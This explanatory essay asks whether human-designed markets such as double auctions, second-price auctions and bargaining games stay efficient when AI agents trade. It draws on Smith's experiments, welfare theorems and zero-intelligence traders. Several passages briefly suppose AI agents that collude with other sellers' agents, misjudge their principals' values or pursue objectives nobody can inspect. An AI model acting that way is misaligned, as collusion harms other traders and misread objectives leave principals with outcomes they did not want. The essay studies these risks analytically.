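# Whether markets designed for people stay efficient when AI agents trade in them

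## What market efficiency means and how human traders achieve it

Stock exchanges, auctions and schemes that match pupils to schools run on rules designed for people, and economists have tested many of those rules on human volunteers. Software now does much of the trading. It is an open question whether these markets still allocate goods to those who value them most when AI agents trade in them. Answering it requires a measure of how well a market works and a record of how well people do in these markets.

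An AI agent is software that makes trading decisions for a person or firm, called its principal. The agent may be a fixed program, a learning algorithm or a large language model working from written instructions. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' bids, offers or reports into an allocation of goods and a set of payments.

### Measuring what a market achieves

A buyer's reservation price is the most they will pay, and a seller's is the least they will accept. When a buyer who would pay up to $3.00 buys from a seller who would accept as little as $1.00, the trade creates a surplus of $2.00, the difference between their reservation prices. The price they agree on affects only how they split the surplus. At $1.50, the buyer gets $1.50 and the seller gets 50 cents. At $2.50, the buyer gets 50 cents and the seller gets $1.50.

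Allocative efficiency is the total surplus from all completed trades divided by the largest surplus possible in that market. Finance writers usually mean something different by efficiency: price efficiency, which is how closely an asset's price reflects what is known about its value.

A small market makes the measure concrete. It has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with one unit to buy or sell, and on each side the reservation prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The economist Vernon Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran this market with students, and Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, have since rebuilt it for language models. To find the largest possible surplus, pair the keenest buyer with the cheapest seller and work down:

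| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $7.50 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | −$0.50 | $7.00 |

The traders in this market can gain at most $7.50 in total. The sixth trade adds nothing because the buyer and seller value the good equally, and a seventh would reduce the total by 50 cents. The total depends on which buyers and sellers trade, regardless of how they are paired.

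The competitive equilibrium is the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell, and the number of trades at that price. Here it is $2.00 and six trades, because six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at $2.00. At $2.25 there are seven willing sellers but only five willing buyers, and at $1.75 there are seven willing buyers but only five willing sellers. If all six trades happen at $2.00, the total gains from trade reach their maximum of $7.50.

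Suppose the buyer who values the good at $3.25 holds out for a bargain until the close and gets nothing, and a buyer who values it at $1.75 trades instead. The number of trades is the same, but the surplus falls by $1.50 to $6.00, and efficiency is 80%. If the $1.75 buyer had displaced the $2.25 buyer instead, the surplus would have fallen by only 50 cents and efficiency would have been 93%. The number of trades is a poor guide to efficiency. All 22 traders could trade without anyone making a loss if the $3.25 buyer bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller and so on down, but those eleven trades would produce no surplus.

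Efficiency depends on the total surplus, however buyers and sellers divide it. If the five worthwhile trades all happen at $2.00, each side gets $3.75 of the $7.50 surplus. At $2.25, sellers get $5.00 and buyers get $2.50, but efficiency is still 100%. An agent that haggles badly can therefore lose its principal a good deal of money without reducing the market's efficiency.

Agents can also trade well on the wrong values. Suppose the buyer's agent with a limit of $3.25 misread its instructions, and the buyer really values the good at $1.75. The agent buys at $2.00, which leaves the buyer 25 cents worse off than not trading. The market still looks perfectly efficient if surplus is calculated from the agents' limits. With the true values, the traders realised $6.00 of a possible $6.25 in surplus.

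### One-shot and continuous double auctions

A double auction is a market in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks. It comes in two main forms.

In the one-shot form, everyone submits sealed orders and the exchange clears them together. *Efficient allocations in double auction markets* (Pennanen, 2021) describes the procedure. Each order names a limit price and a quantity. The exchange ranks buy orders from the highest price down and sell orders from the lowest price up, then matches units until the next seller's limit exceeds the next buyer's. All matched traders deal at a single clearing price. With honest orders, the example market clears six units at $2.00. Without the two traders whose limits are $2.00, any price from $1.75 to $2.25 would clear the remaining five units, and the exchange would need a rule for choosing one, such as taking the midpoint.

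Pennanen shows that clearing of this kind maximises surplus as calculated from the submitted orders, but those orders need not match traders' values and costs. Suppose every buyer in the example shaded their bid to 30 cents below their value and every seller shaded their ask to 30 cents above their cost. The fifth pair would not trade, because the bid would be $1.95 and the ask $2.05, and the market would clear four units for a surplus of $7.00. With 60 cents of shading, it would clear three units for $6.00. Modest shading loses little surplus because the first trades it prevents are the ones worth least.

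In the continuous form, as *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (Rollins and Cliff, 2020) describes it, any buyer can announce a bid at any time, any seller can announce an offer, or ask, and anyone can accept a price from the other side. Most large financial exchanges work this way. The gap between the best standing bid and the best standing ask is called the spread, and a trader who accepts the other side's price crosses the spread. Trades happen one after another at different prices instead of clearing all at once, and nobody ranks the traders first. An early deal can therefore go to the wrong person. For example, the $1.75 buyer may meet the $0.75 seller early on and agree on $1.25, since both gain from the trade. It isn't obvious that this procedure should come close to $7.50.

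### Smith's classroom markets

Smith began these experiments in 1955 and ran them mostly in class, with engineering, economics and business undergraduates. Work that grew out of them earned him the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002. He randomly divided each group into buyers and sellers and gave every student a card with a private reservation price, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. He told the students to treat the difference between this limit and the trading price as pure profit, but to prefer trading at the limit to not trading at all. He did not pay them in the main series of experiments.

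A trading period lasted five to ten minutes. Anyone could raise a hand and shout a bid or an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Two students who made a deal dropped out until the next period, when everyone started again with the same card. Each trader knew only their own card and what they had heard, so no one could have calculated the equilibrium.

To measure how close prices came to equilibrium, Smith used a "coefficient of convergence", alpha:

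α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

P₀ is the equilibrium price, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of actual prices around P₀. Because σ₀ measures deviations from the equilibrium price rather than the average price, a market where everyone trades at the same wrong price still gets a bad score. With an equilibrium price of $2.00, an alpha of 11.8 means prices typically miss equilibrium by about 24 cents, and an alpha of 3.5 means they miss by about 7 cents.

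The table below shows the results of the 22-trader market. Smith published no efficiency figures, so the last column is calculated from his record of who traded.

| Period | Trades | Mean price | Alpha | Implied efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8 | 67–100% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1 | 67–100% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2 | 67–100% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5 | 93% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5 | 100% |

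In the fifth period there were six trades, and none involved a buyer with a card below $2.00 or a seller with a card above it. The six buyers and six sellers who should have traded must therefore all have done so, which gives the full surplus of $7.50. In the fourth period, one buyer and one seller traded who should not have. Every price in the experiment was between $1.70 and $2.25, so the buyer can only have held the $1.75 card and the seller the $2.25 card, and the surplus was $7.00. The surplus in each of the first three periods could lie anywhere in a wide range, because one buyer and one seller who should have traded did not, and we can't tell from Smith's counts which ones they were.

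The human benchmark in this market is therefore strong, but only for the later periods. It also rests on a single group of students, and alpha and efficiency did not move together. Prices were about as tightly bunched in the fourth period as in the third, but the fourth was the only period in which the wrong people certainly traded.

### How the prices got there

Smith attributes the convergence to traders correcting their mistakes. A seller who accepts a low price early in a period hears later units sell for more, and holds out for more the next time. This is clear in his seventh experiment, where sellers had much more to gain at equilibrium than buyers did and several sold early at very low prices. Alpha, his measure of how far prices stray from equilibrium, fell from 49.1 to 22.2, then to 7.1, and reached 2.7 in the sixth period.

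Smith also tried to work out what determines how fast the price moves towards equilibrium. The textbook rule, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, is that the price moves in proportion to the gap between the quantity wanted and the quantity offered. Smith proposed that it moves in proportion to what he called excess rent, which is the total profit all willing traders would make if every one of them could deal at the current price, minus the total profit available at equilibrium. It consists of gains that some traders hope for but cannot all have. In the 22-trader market, a price of $2.25 leaves two sellers too many and an excess rent of 25 cents, while a price of $2.50 leaves four too many and an excess rent of $1.00. The price should therefore move back towards $2.00 twice as fast from $2.50 as from $2.25 under Walras's rule, and four times as fast under Smith's. His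 regressions supported the excess-rent rule over Walras's.

His explanation was psychological. A trader with little to gain at the going price bargains hard, while one with a lot to gain gives way rather than risk losing the deal. If that is right, these markets reached equilibrium partly because people were willing to settle, and software may not behave the same way.

The rules mattered as well. Smith attached two conditions to his conclusion: traders must not collude, and all bids, offers and deals must be public. Several of the other experiments show how easily the result weakens:

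- When every seller had the same cost, $3.10, prices settled about 20 cents above equilibrium and stayed there even after he cut demand. The sellers simply would not sell for nothing. In a later run he paid traders their profits in cash, plus five cents for making any deal at all, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10.
- When he raised demand partway through an experiment, prices overshot the new equilibrium and two sellers whose costs were too high managed to sell. They were priced out again one period later. This happened in a class of graduate students in economic theory, who until then had produced the tightest prices of the whole series, with an alpha as low as 0.6.
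- When only sellers could quote prices, the first five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 in a market with an equilibrium of $2.25. Having seen later buyers pay far less, they refused high offers from then on, and prices stayed below equilibrium until he let buyers bid again.

The second of these affects how well the benchmark applies to real markets, where supply and demand keep shifting. Smith explained that he held them fixed so that the traders could learn.

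Other researchers have repeated the basic finding many times. Pennanen (2026), *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, cites a recent large-scale study by Barbara Ikica and colleagues, which attributed convergence to centralised clearing rather than centralised information about prices. Theory has lagged behind these findings. Many earlier models produced convergence by assuming particular, often sophisticated, bidding strategies, so the convergence came from the traders' behaviour rather than the market mechanism. Pennanen's model instead repeats a one-shot auction in which traders bid the price at which they would be indifferent between trading and not trading, given what they currently hold. Any allocation and price the process settles near is a competitive equilibrium, though early trades at the wrong price may have redistributed some wealth. This result applies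 to traders who do not bid strategically, whereas Smith's students clearly tried to get better terms and still reached equilibrium.

### Where people fail too

The discussion so far concerns goods for which each unit has its own cost, but many sellers must pay a cost to produce anything at all. A power station has to start up before it can sell any electricity, and an airline has to fly the whole plane even for one passenger. Economists call this cost avoidable because a seller who produces nothing does not pay it.

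Suppose a plant costs $10 to start and $1 for each unit it makes, up to ten units, and ten buyers would each pay $3 for a unit. Running the plant at full capacity costs $20 and creates $30 of value, a surplus of $10. But the owner has to sell one unit at a time. At $2.50 a unit, the owner needs seven sales to cover the costs. If only five buyers buy, the owner loses $2.50, so a cautious owner may never start the plant. Goeree, Lindsay and Del Pozo (2026), in *Avoidable Costs and Market Design*, call this an exposure problem. It arises because the efficient outcome needs many traders to act together, while the continuous double auction only lets them deal in pairs.

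Van Boening and Wilcox (1996), in *Avoidable Cost*, put people into continuous double auctions with large avoidable costs. Efficiency fell and the markets became unstable, though people still did far better than "zero-intelligence" programs, which bid at random. Goeree and Lindsay (2020), in *The Exposure Problem and Market Design*, studied a related problem, in which a trader who starts a chain of deals and cannot finish it is left with a loss. Human traders in a continuous double auction achieved 55% efficiency when exposure to this loss was low and 20% when it was high.

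A market of AI agents that wastes half the surplus when there are start-up costs may be doing no worse than people would. Its efficiency should be compared with that of human traders in the same environment, not with the high efficiencies of the simple one-good market. Human traders also lose efficiency in some markets without start-up costs. Goeree and Lindsay (2012), in *Stabilizing the Economy*, ran double auctions in an artificial economy of several linked goods, which the economist Herbert Scarf had devised in 1960 to show that prices can circle an equilibrium forever. With human traders, prices did circle, and efficiency suffered.

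A different market mechanism can remedy the exposure problem. A package market lets a seller offer ten units for at least $20 in total or none at all, so no one is left with a partly completed trade. In the 2020 experiments, it raised efficiency from 55% to 82% where exposure was low, and from 20% to 89% where it was high. Goeree and colleagues have since tested the idea on avoidable costs, comparing two forms of continuous double auction with two markets in which traders submit whole schedules of prices for different quantities. The schedule markets were substantially more efficient and protected sellers better from losses. They performed best when traders could keep revising their schedules during trading.

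## What economic theory assumes about market participants

Smith's students reached an efficient outcome that none of them could have calculated. Economists have proved several results about when markets reach efficient outcomes, and each relies on assumptions about how traders choose. AI agents may not satisfy those assumptions, though some of the results rely on much weaker ones than others.

### The first welfare theorem

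The best-known result, the first welfare theorem, is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. This means that no feasible reallocation would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If a buyer's gain is the value of the good to them minus what they pay, and a seller's gain is the payment minus their cost, then a Pareto efficient outcome also maximizes total surplus, the sum of these gains. If a change could increase total surplus, the people who gained from it could compensate those who lost and still be better off.

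*Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs* (Quint, 2014) proves the first welfare theorem by contradiction. Suppose another allocation would suit one consumer, Bob, better than the equilibrium allocation and everyone else at least as well. Bob could not have afforded his new bundle at the equilibrium prices, or he would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, since otherwise they could have afforded something better than what they chose. So the new allocation costs more in total. If people are only swapping existing goods, that is impossible, because the same goods at the same prices cost the same. If firms also produce goods, some firm must have passed up a higher profit, which no firm does in equilibrium.

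The key assumption is that everyone takes prices as given and buys or sells as much as suits them. The proof that markets are efficient also requires each person to buy the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Its first step is that any bundle a person would have preferred must have been too expensive for them. If software shops for someone and misjudges their tastes, they may have been able to afford a bundle they prefer, and that step fails.

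The theorem doesn't cover how a market reaches equilibrium, and some markets have none. Quint gives the example of two people who each own one unit of each of two goods. One wants the goods only in equal amounts, while the other cares only about whichever good they have more of. At any positive prices, the first refuses to trade and the second wants to swap all of one good for the other, so no prices clear the market.

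### Truthful bidding in the second-price auction

The second-price auction requires less of its participants. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* explains why the best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose a bidder values the item at v and the highest bid from anyone else is p. A bid above p wins and earns v − p, and a bid below p earns nothing. The bidder therefore wants to win when v is above p and lose when v is below p, and bidding exactly v achieves both.

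Suppose a bidder values the item at $100. If the highest rival bid is $80, any bid above $80 earns the bidder $20, while a bid of $75 misses that gain. If the highest rival bid is $110, a bid of $120 wins the item but loses $10. Bidding below $100 never lowers the price the bidder pays, because the highest rival bid sets it.

Economists call this auction strategy-proof because no participant can gain by misreporting what they want. When everyone bids honestly, the item goes to the person who values it most. Nobody has to predict what the others will do, so even a simple program can bid optimally.

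The agent must still know how much its principal values the item. As in the double auction, an agent that misjudges that value can win the item for someone who doesn't value it most, even though the auction looks efficient.

### Why two-sided trade loses surplus

In a double auction or a negotiation, buyers and sellers both have private information. Suppose one buyer with value b meets one seller with cost s, and a mediator extends the second-price idea to both. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can influence their own price, so both report honestly and trade whenever b exceeds s. But if b is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and someone else has to supply the missing 0.5, an amount equal to the entire surplus.

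Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer scheme avoids the problem. If it is uncertain whether the buyer values the good more than the seller does, no mechanism can achieve all of the following:

- honest reporting is each trader's best response
- nobody expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider puts in money
- every worthwhile trade happens

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) give a compact proof in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. It is easiest to follow when the buyer's value b and the seller's cost s are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average surplus is then 1/6 per encounter, counting encounters with no worthwhile trade as zero, so the mediator's average shortfall is also 1/6. Any other mechanism that always produces the efficient trade and rewards honest reporting must give traders the same expected payoffs as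 this one, apart from a fixed fee. The fees would have to cover the shortfall. But a buyer with value 0 or a seller with cost 1 expects to gain nothing, and would refuse to take part if charged any fee. The mediator can't charge only the others, because traders would then misreport to avoid the fee.

The theorem also covers bargaining that unfolds over time, so AI agents can't get around it by exchanging offers faster or for longer. But if every possible buyer values the good more than every possible seller, a fixed price in between makes trade efficient. Efficient trade may also be possible when the buyer's and seller's values are correlated. The proof also assumes that traders are risk-neutral.

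Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that when a buyer and a seller have private information, the best feasible mechanism always captures at least half of the possible gains from trade, whatever the distributions of values and costs. They also proved that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had shown only that the guarantee was between 0.317 and 0.736.

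### A bargaining game in which strategy costs 16%

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple game of this kind. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise they don't trade.

Keep b and s uniform between 0 and 1. Honest offers would realise the whole surplus, but a seller can do better by asking for more. Raising the ask x by a small amount adds half that amount to the price of every trade that still goes through, and costs the seller the trades that were only just possible, each worth x − s. In the game's linear equilibrium the two effects balance on both sides:

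Seller's offer = 2s/3 + 1/4

Buyer's offer = 2b/3 + 1/12

The buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A buyer with value 0.8 and a seller with cost 0.3 offer about 0.62 and 0.45, and trade at 0.53. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the offers are about 0.48 and 0.52, so they don't trade and lose the surplus of 0.2 that a trade would have produced.

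To find the total loss, let d = b − s. For positive d its probability density is 1 − d, so the realised surplus is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the full surplus of 1/6. The traders miss 7/16 of the worthwhile deals but only 5/32 of the surplus, because the deals they miss have the smallest gains. Ausubel and colleagues note that no unsubsidised, voluntary mechanism can achieve more than this 84% with these values.

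Comparing this equilibrium with honest play gives the average gain per encounter:

| Who shades their offer | Efficiency | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Seller only, as profitably as possible | 89% | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Both, in equilibrium | 84% | 0.070 | 0.070 |

When a seller's agent learns to ask for more than the seller's true cost and buyers still bid honestly, the seller's gains from trade rise by a third and the buyers' fall by more than half. If both sides use strategic agents, both end up worse off than if neither did. More strategic traders therefore do not necessarily make a market more efficient, and benchmarks that rank agents by the profit they earn for the people they represent may be poor measures of efficiency. Among the three language models that Struski and colleagues tested, the smallest produced the most efficient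 double auction.

Honest agents alone wouldn't solve this, because their principals can lie to them. If a seller whose cost is 0.3 tells a truthful agent that it is 0.45, the agent will offer to sell at 0.45, just as a strategic seller would.

Traders reach even 84% only if they settle on the linear equilibrium. If every buyer instead offers 0 and every seller asks for 1, nobody trades, and no one can gain by changing only their own offer. The linear equilibrium also requires people to walk away from known gains. Ausubel and colleagues point out that in 7/32 of encounters, the offers reveal that both sides could gain a little from trading, but the rules forbid the trade. People would be tempted to renegotiate, and expecting to do so would change their first offers. A program could be better than people at walking away, if its principal let it.

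### How the loss shrinks in larger markets

Competition removes most of this problem. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies a one-shot double auction with m buyers and m sellers. In any equilibrium, traders misreport by an amount of order 1/m, and the inefficiency is of order 1/m². With ten times as many traders, misreporting falls to roughly a tenth and the inefficiency to roughly a hundredth.

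Suppose that in a very large market, values and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that half the buyers and half the sellers should trade, at a price of 0.50. If everyone shades by δ, the trades near the margin are lost. Both the number of lost trades and their average surplus are proportional to δ, so the loss is proportional to δ². In this market it is 4δ² of the total surplus. Shading by 0.1 loses 4% of the surplus, and shading by 0.01 loses 0.04%.

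Efficiency also depends on the market's rules. The working-paper version of the 1994 article compared the double auction with a fixed-price mechanism, whose inefficiency is of order 1/√m, so having ten times as many traders reduces the loss only to about a third of its original size.

This is probably the most reassuring result for markets of AI agents, but it assumes equilibrium. Traders shade less in a big market because they understand that a greedy offer will probably lose them the trade. If agents instead shade by 0.1 out of habit, the loss stays at 4% however large the market is.

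### Assumptions that AI agents may break

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are the most direct in doubting that these results carry over to AI agents. They start with the problem that an agent may not choose what the person it acts for wants. Nobody can write down their preferences over every possible purchase, just as no contract can cover every contingency. Developers also can't be sure what objective an agent has learned in training.

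Hadfield and Koh argue that this gap causes two distortions. The agent may buy the wrong things at the going prices, as a person who made mistakes would. The mistakes may also move prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. The price distortion disappears if each consumer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model could easily violate the independence condition, since they may all make the same mistake.

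The large market above shows how different the two cases are. Suppose sellers are honest but buyers' agents misjudge their principals' values by 0.1:

| Mistakes by buyers' agents | Price | Efficiency | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Independent: half too high, half too low | 0.50 | 98% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Shared: all too high | 0.55 | 99% | 0.096 | 0.151 |

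The shared mistake wastes less surplus because it leaves the ranking of buyers intact and only adds some trades that shouldn't happen. But buyers lose 23% of their gains, mostly to sellers. The shared mistake would therefore look like the milder problem in a study that measured only efficiency.

Shared mistakes can also benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Yifan Dai and Koh in which gaps between agents' choices and consumers' preferences lower market prices, and consumers gain overall despite the losses from their agents' mistakes.

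Economic theory also assumes that traders maximise value minus payment, but many automated bidders don't. An auto-bidder in an advertising auction may pursue as many sales as possible within a budget, and the second-price proof doesn't apply to that goal. Principals may also deliberately choose a different objective. Hadfield and Koh revive the old point that people can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. There is a limit to how tough a human negotiator they can find, but they can in principle give software any preferences. If both sides use tougher agents, those agents may refuse reasonable deals, and both sides lose the surplus.

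Software agents could also relax some of these assumptions in ways that help markets. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that each side's value is private. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can condition their play on each other's source code, which can sustain cooperation in games where people would have no reason to trust each other. If agents could verify each other's true price limits this way, the theorem would no longer apply. But principals would still have a reason to give their agents false limits, so reading the code might not be enough.

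### Market-institution alignment

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals people intend. Struski and colleagues propose a different kind, market-institution alignment, which means that agents in a given market reach the same outcome that people do. They count collusion as a failure of this alignment, along with simpler problems such as not closing profitable deals.

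An agent can have one kind of alignment without the other. Sellers' agents that collude may serve their principals very well while the market fails. An agent that accepts the first profitable offer may help the market reach full efficiency even if it serves its principal badly. Agents that misread their principals' wishes could even pass a test of market-institution alignment, because an experimenter who hands out reservation prices cannot tell when those prices differ from the principals' own.

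Under Struski and colleagues' definition, a language model is not aligned with the institution if the outcome falls short. This seems too quick to attribute the failure to the model, since they also suggest that markets of language-model agents might need different rules. To find out whether the rules or the traders caused a failure, a researcher can hold one fixed and change the other. In Goeree and Lindsay's experiments, the traders were people throughout, and moving to a package market raised efficiency from 20% to 89%, so the original rules caused most of the inefficiency. Where people do well and AI agents do badly under the same rules, the agents cause the difference, although changing the rules may still be the easiest remedy.

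Theory provides a second check by showing how much lost surplus to attribute to the agents. Suppose two AI agents play Chatterjee and Samuelson's game and realise 60% of the surplus. Self-interested traders can't exceed 84% in any equilibrium, under those rules or any other voluntary rules without a subsidy. Private information therefore accounts for 16 of the missing 40 percentage points, and only the other 24 are attributable to the agents.

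### Two forecasts

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes the optimistic case for AI agents in markets. Its title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers, explain much of how firms and markets are organised. AI agents could do most of this work for very little. They could compare every offer instead of the first few, and they would be hard to sway with advertising that carries no information. Firms that profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract, would lose that income, and producers would get clearer signals about what people want. Agents could bring these benefits without being perfect, as long as they do better than busy people who stop searching early.

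Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make better market designs practical. Their main example is deferred acceptance, a matching procedure in which applicants apply to employers in order of preference and each employer provisionally holds on to the best applicant so far. The result is stable, in that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got, and the procedure is strategy-proof for the applicants. But everyone has to rank their options, which is impractical for a person facing thousands of jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a few paragraphs about what the person wants, or from their past choices, such as a home buyer repeatedly favouring houses near parks.

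Markets with AI agents may not be efficient. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers get too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. If agents make buyers better at comparing prices, sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences for similar goods, but it largely didn't. Agents that reveal their users' preferences may also let firms charge each customer a different price, which could raise total surplus while firms take most of the gain.

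Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* illustrates the congestion problem with a simulation of customers looking for service providers. AI agents improved the matches while the market was small. Once every customer had an agent, requests rose fivefold, providers' response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the problem was largely due to the market's rules. The size of the drop presumably depends on how much capacity the simulated providers had, so the 88% shouldn't be read as a forecast.

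Hadfield and Koh agree that transaction costs will probably fall, but they argue that economists don't know what kind of agent they are modelling. Some experiments find that language models behave much like textbook economic agents, while others find that their preferences are unstable and hard to steer. Findings about today's models may not hold for later ones, and small differences from human behaviour can grow once many agents react to each other. If the theorems about market efficiency assume that people pursue their own interests, it isn't clear how much of them still holds when software pursues goals that nobody can inspect.

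That is a good reason not to rely on the theorems, but a weaker reason to expect inefficient markets. The theorems give sufficient conditions for efficiency, so a market may be efficient without meeting them. Smith's students weren't price-takers either, and they still reached equilibrium.

Much of the disagreement probably depends on how hard it is to convey the principal's wishes to the agent. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house, where the agent mostly needs to know how the owner weighs price against speed, with buying one, where dozens of features matter and small errors add up. Their optimism therefore looks most justified for sellers, and Hadfield and Koh's doubts for buyers.

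### Institutions built for agents

If existing rules don't suit AI agents, one response is to build markets specifically for them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another. They ask whether people design such an economy or it emerges on its own, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people intervene.

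Tomašev and colleagues propose, among other things, auctions to divide resources fairly, separate currencies for agents, and "mission economies" that direct agents' work towards shared goals. For example, if two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, one can give way in return for agent currency and spend it on something its user cares about more. A separate currency could also slow the spread of a crash from the agents' markets to everyone else's. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, as they acknowledge, and no single actor controls how open the agents' economy becomes to the wider economy. New currencies also wouldn't make agents equally capable, so people with better agents may keep getting better deals.

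Hadfield and Koh emphasise legal institutions. Trade among people relies on registered identities, enforceable contracts and records of past conduct, and AI agents currently lack equivalents. One option is to register each agent to a person or firm that is responsible for everything it does. Another is to give agents legal personhood, with assets that a court could seize.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, would intervene earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. They propose mediators, meaning any bodies or mechanisms that shape those choices through bans, payments, recommendations or information. In their main example, two parties each choose an expensive or a cheap model to negotiate a contract, and the second party can add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Whatever the other does, each gains by choosing the cheap model, and the second gains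 by adding the tool. They then earn 3.90 each, but both would have earned more with expensive models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23).

If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but their combined payoff rises to 8.47. The first party's payoff rises to 4.62, while the second's falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can leave some parties worse off and that badly designed intervention can do more harm than good. They chose the payoffs to illustrate the problem, so the example shows that it is possible but not that it is common.

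A mediator can spend less by promising payments than by imposing bans. In another of their examples, two parties do well only if their agents use the same communication format, but they disagree about which one. The mediator promises the first party a bonus if it uses its preferred format and the second party doesn't. The first party will then use that format whatever the second does, so the second uses it too, and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

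In two-sided trade, however, using payments to undo the loss is expensive. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's setting, a mediator would have to contribute at least 1/6 (0.167) per encounter, on average, to make every worthwhile trade happen. That equals the entire possible surplus, but it would recover only the 0.026 lost to strategic offers.

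## Simple trading programs and the efficiency of the double auction

In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules. They kept the rules but replaced human traders with programs that bid at random, and the programs did about as well as people.

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that he began teaching program trading after the press blamed it for the 1987 stock market crash. His students traded with each other in a computerised double auction and then wrote programs to trade in their place. They wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one in a single line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and a seller asked a random amount between its cost and $200. The programs had no memory and were not written to maximise profit. Prices still ended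 up near equilibrium, and efficiency was around 99%, almost the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a software error that would explain this, and found many errors but none that changed the result.

### Random bids with and without a ban on losses

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the published experiment, which used five sets of supply and demand curves. Each market had 12 traders. Business students traded for four minutes at a time and programs for 30 seconds. Every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks. Gode and Sunder called their programs "zero-intelligence" traders and made two versions. The constrained version could not quote a price at which it would lose money, while the unconstrained version could quote any whole number from 1 to 200.

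| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Close to 99% | Converged to equilibrium |
| Random programs, no losses allowed | Close to 99% | Converged, with more noise |
| Random programs, losses allowed | About 90% | Did not converge |

The unconstrained programs' 90% efficiency is less impressive than it looks. Programs that ignore their own limits will eventually trade every unit they can, including those that should not change hands. In Smith's 22-trader market, they would make eleven trades and produce no surplus. They presumably scored 90% because the unwanted trades lost fairly little surplus in the markets that Gode and Sunder chose.

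The ban on losses therefore accounts for much of the market's efficiency, and it isn't obvious that the ban is part of the market's rules. Sunder regards it as almost indistinguishable from the budget limits that markets impose anyway. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* disputes this, arguing that the constrained programs are more rational than their name suggests because their trades always leave them better off. An exchange that doesn't know its traders' limits can't enforce the ban, but a principal can do so by building a price limit into the agent's software, provided the limit is correct.

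### Why random bids complete the right trades

Sunder lists three ways for a market to lose surplus. Traders can make deals at a loss, they can fail to agree on worthwhile deals, or traders who would add less surplus can displace those who would add more. The ban on trading at a loss prevents only the first.

Repetition mostly eliminates the second. Suppose a buyer values a unit at $1, a seller's cost is zero, and both name random prices between zero and $1. The bid is at least as high as the ask half the time, so efficiency is 50% if they get only one attempt. If they keep drawing new prices, they trade within five rounds 97% of the time. The random buyer bids only half its value on average, which is very heavy shading, but this hardly matters when the buyer can keep bidding.

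Displacement is harder to prevent, but random bidding limits it because a trader with more to gain has a wider range of acceptable prices. If the best ask is $2.00, a random buyer with a limit of $3.25 has a 38% chance of bidding at least that much on each turn. With a limit of $2.25 the chance is 11%, and with a limit of $1.75 it is zero. Sellers with high costs are at the same disadvantage, since they can hold the best ask only while every seller with lower costs happens to be asking more.

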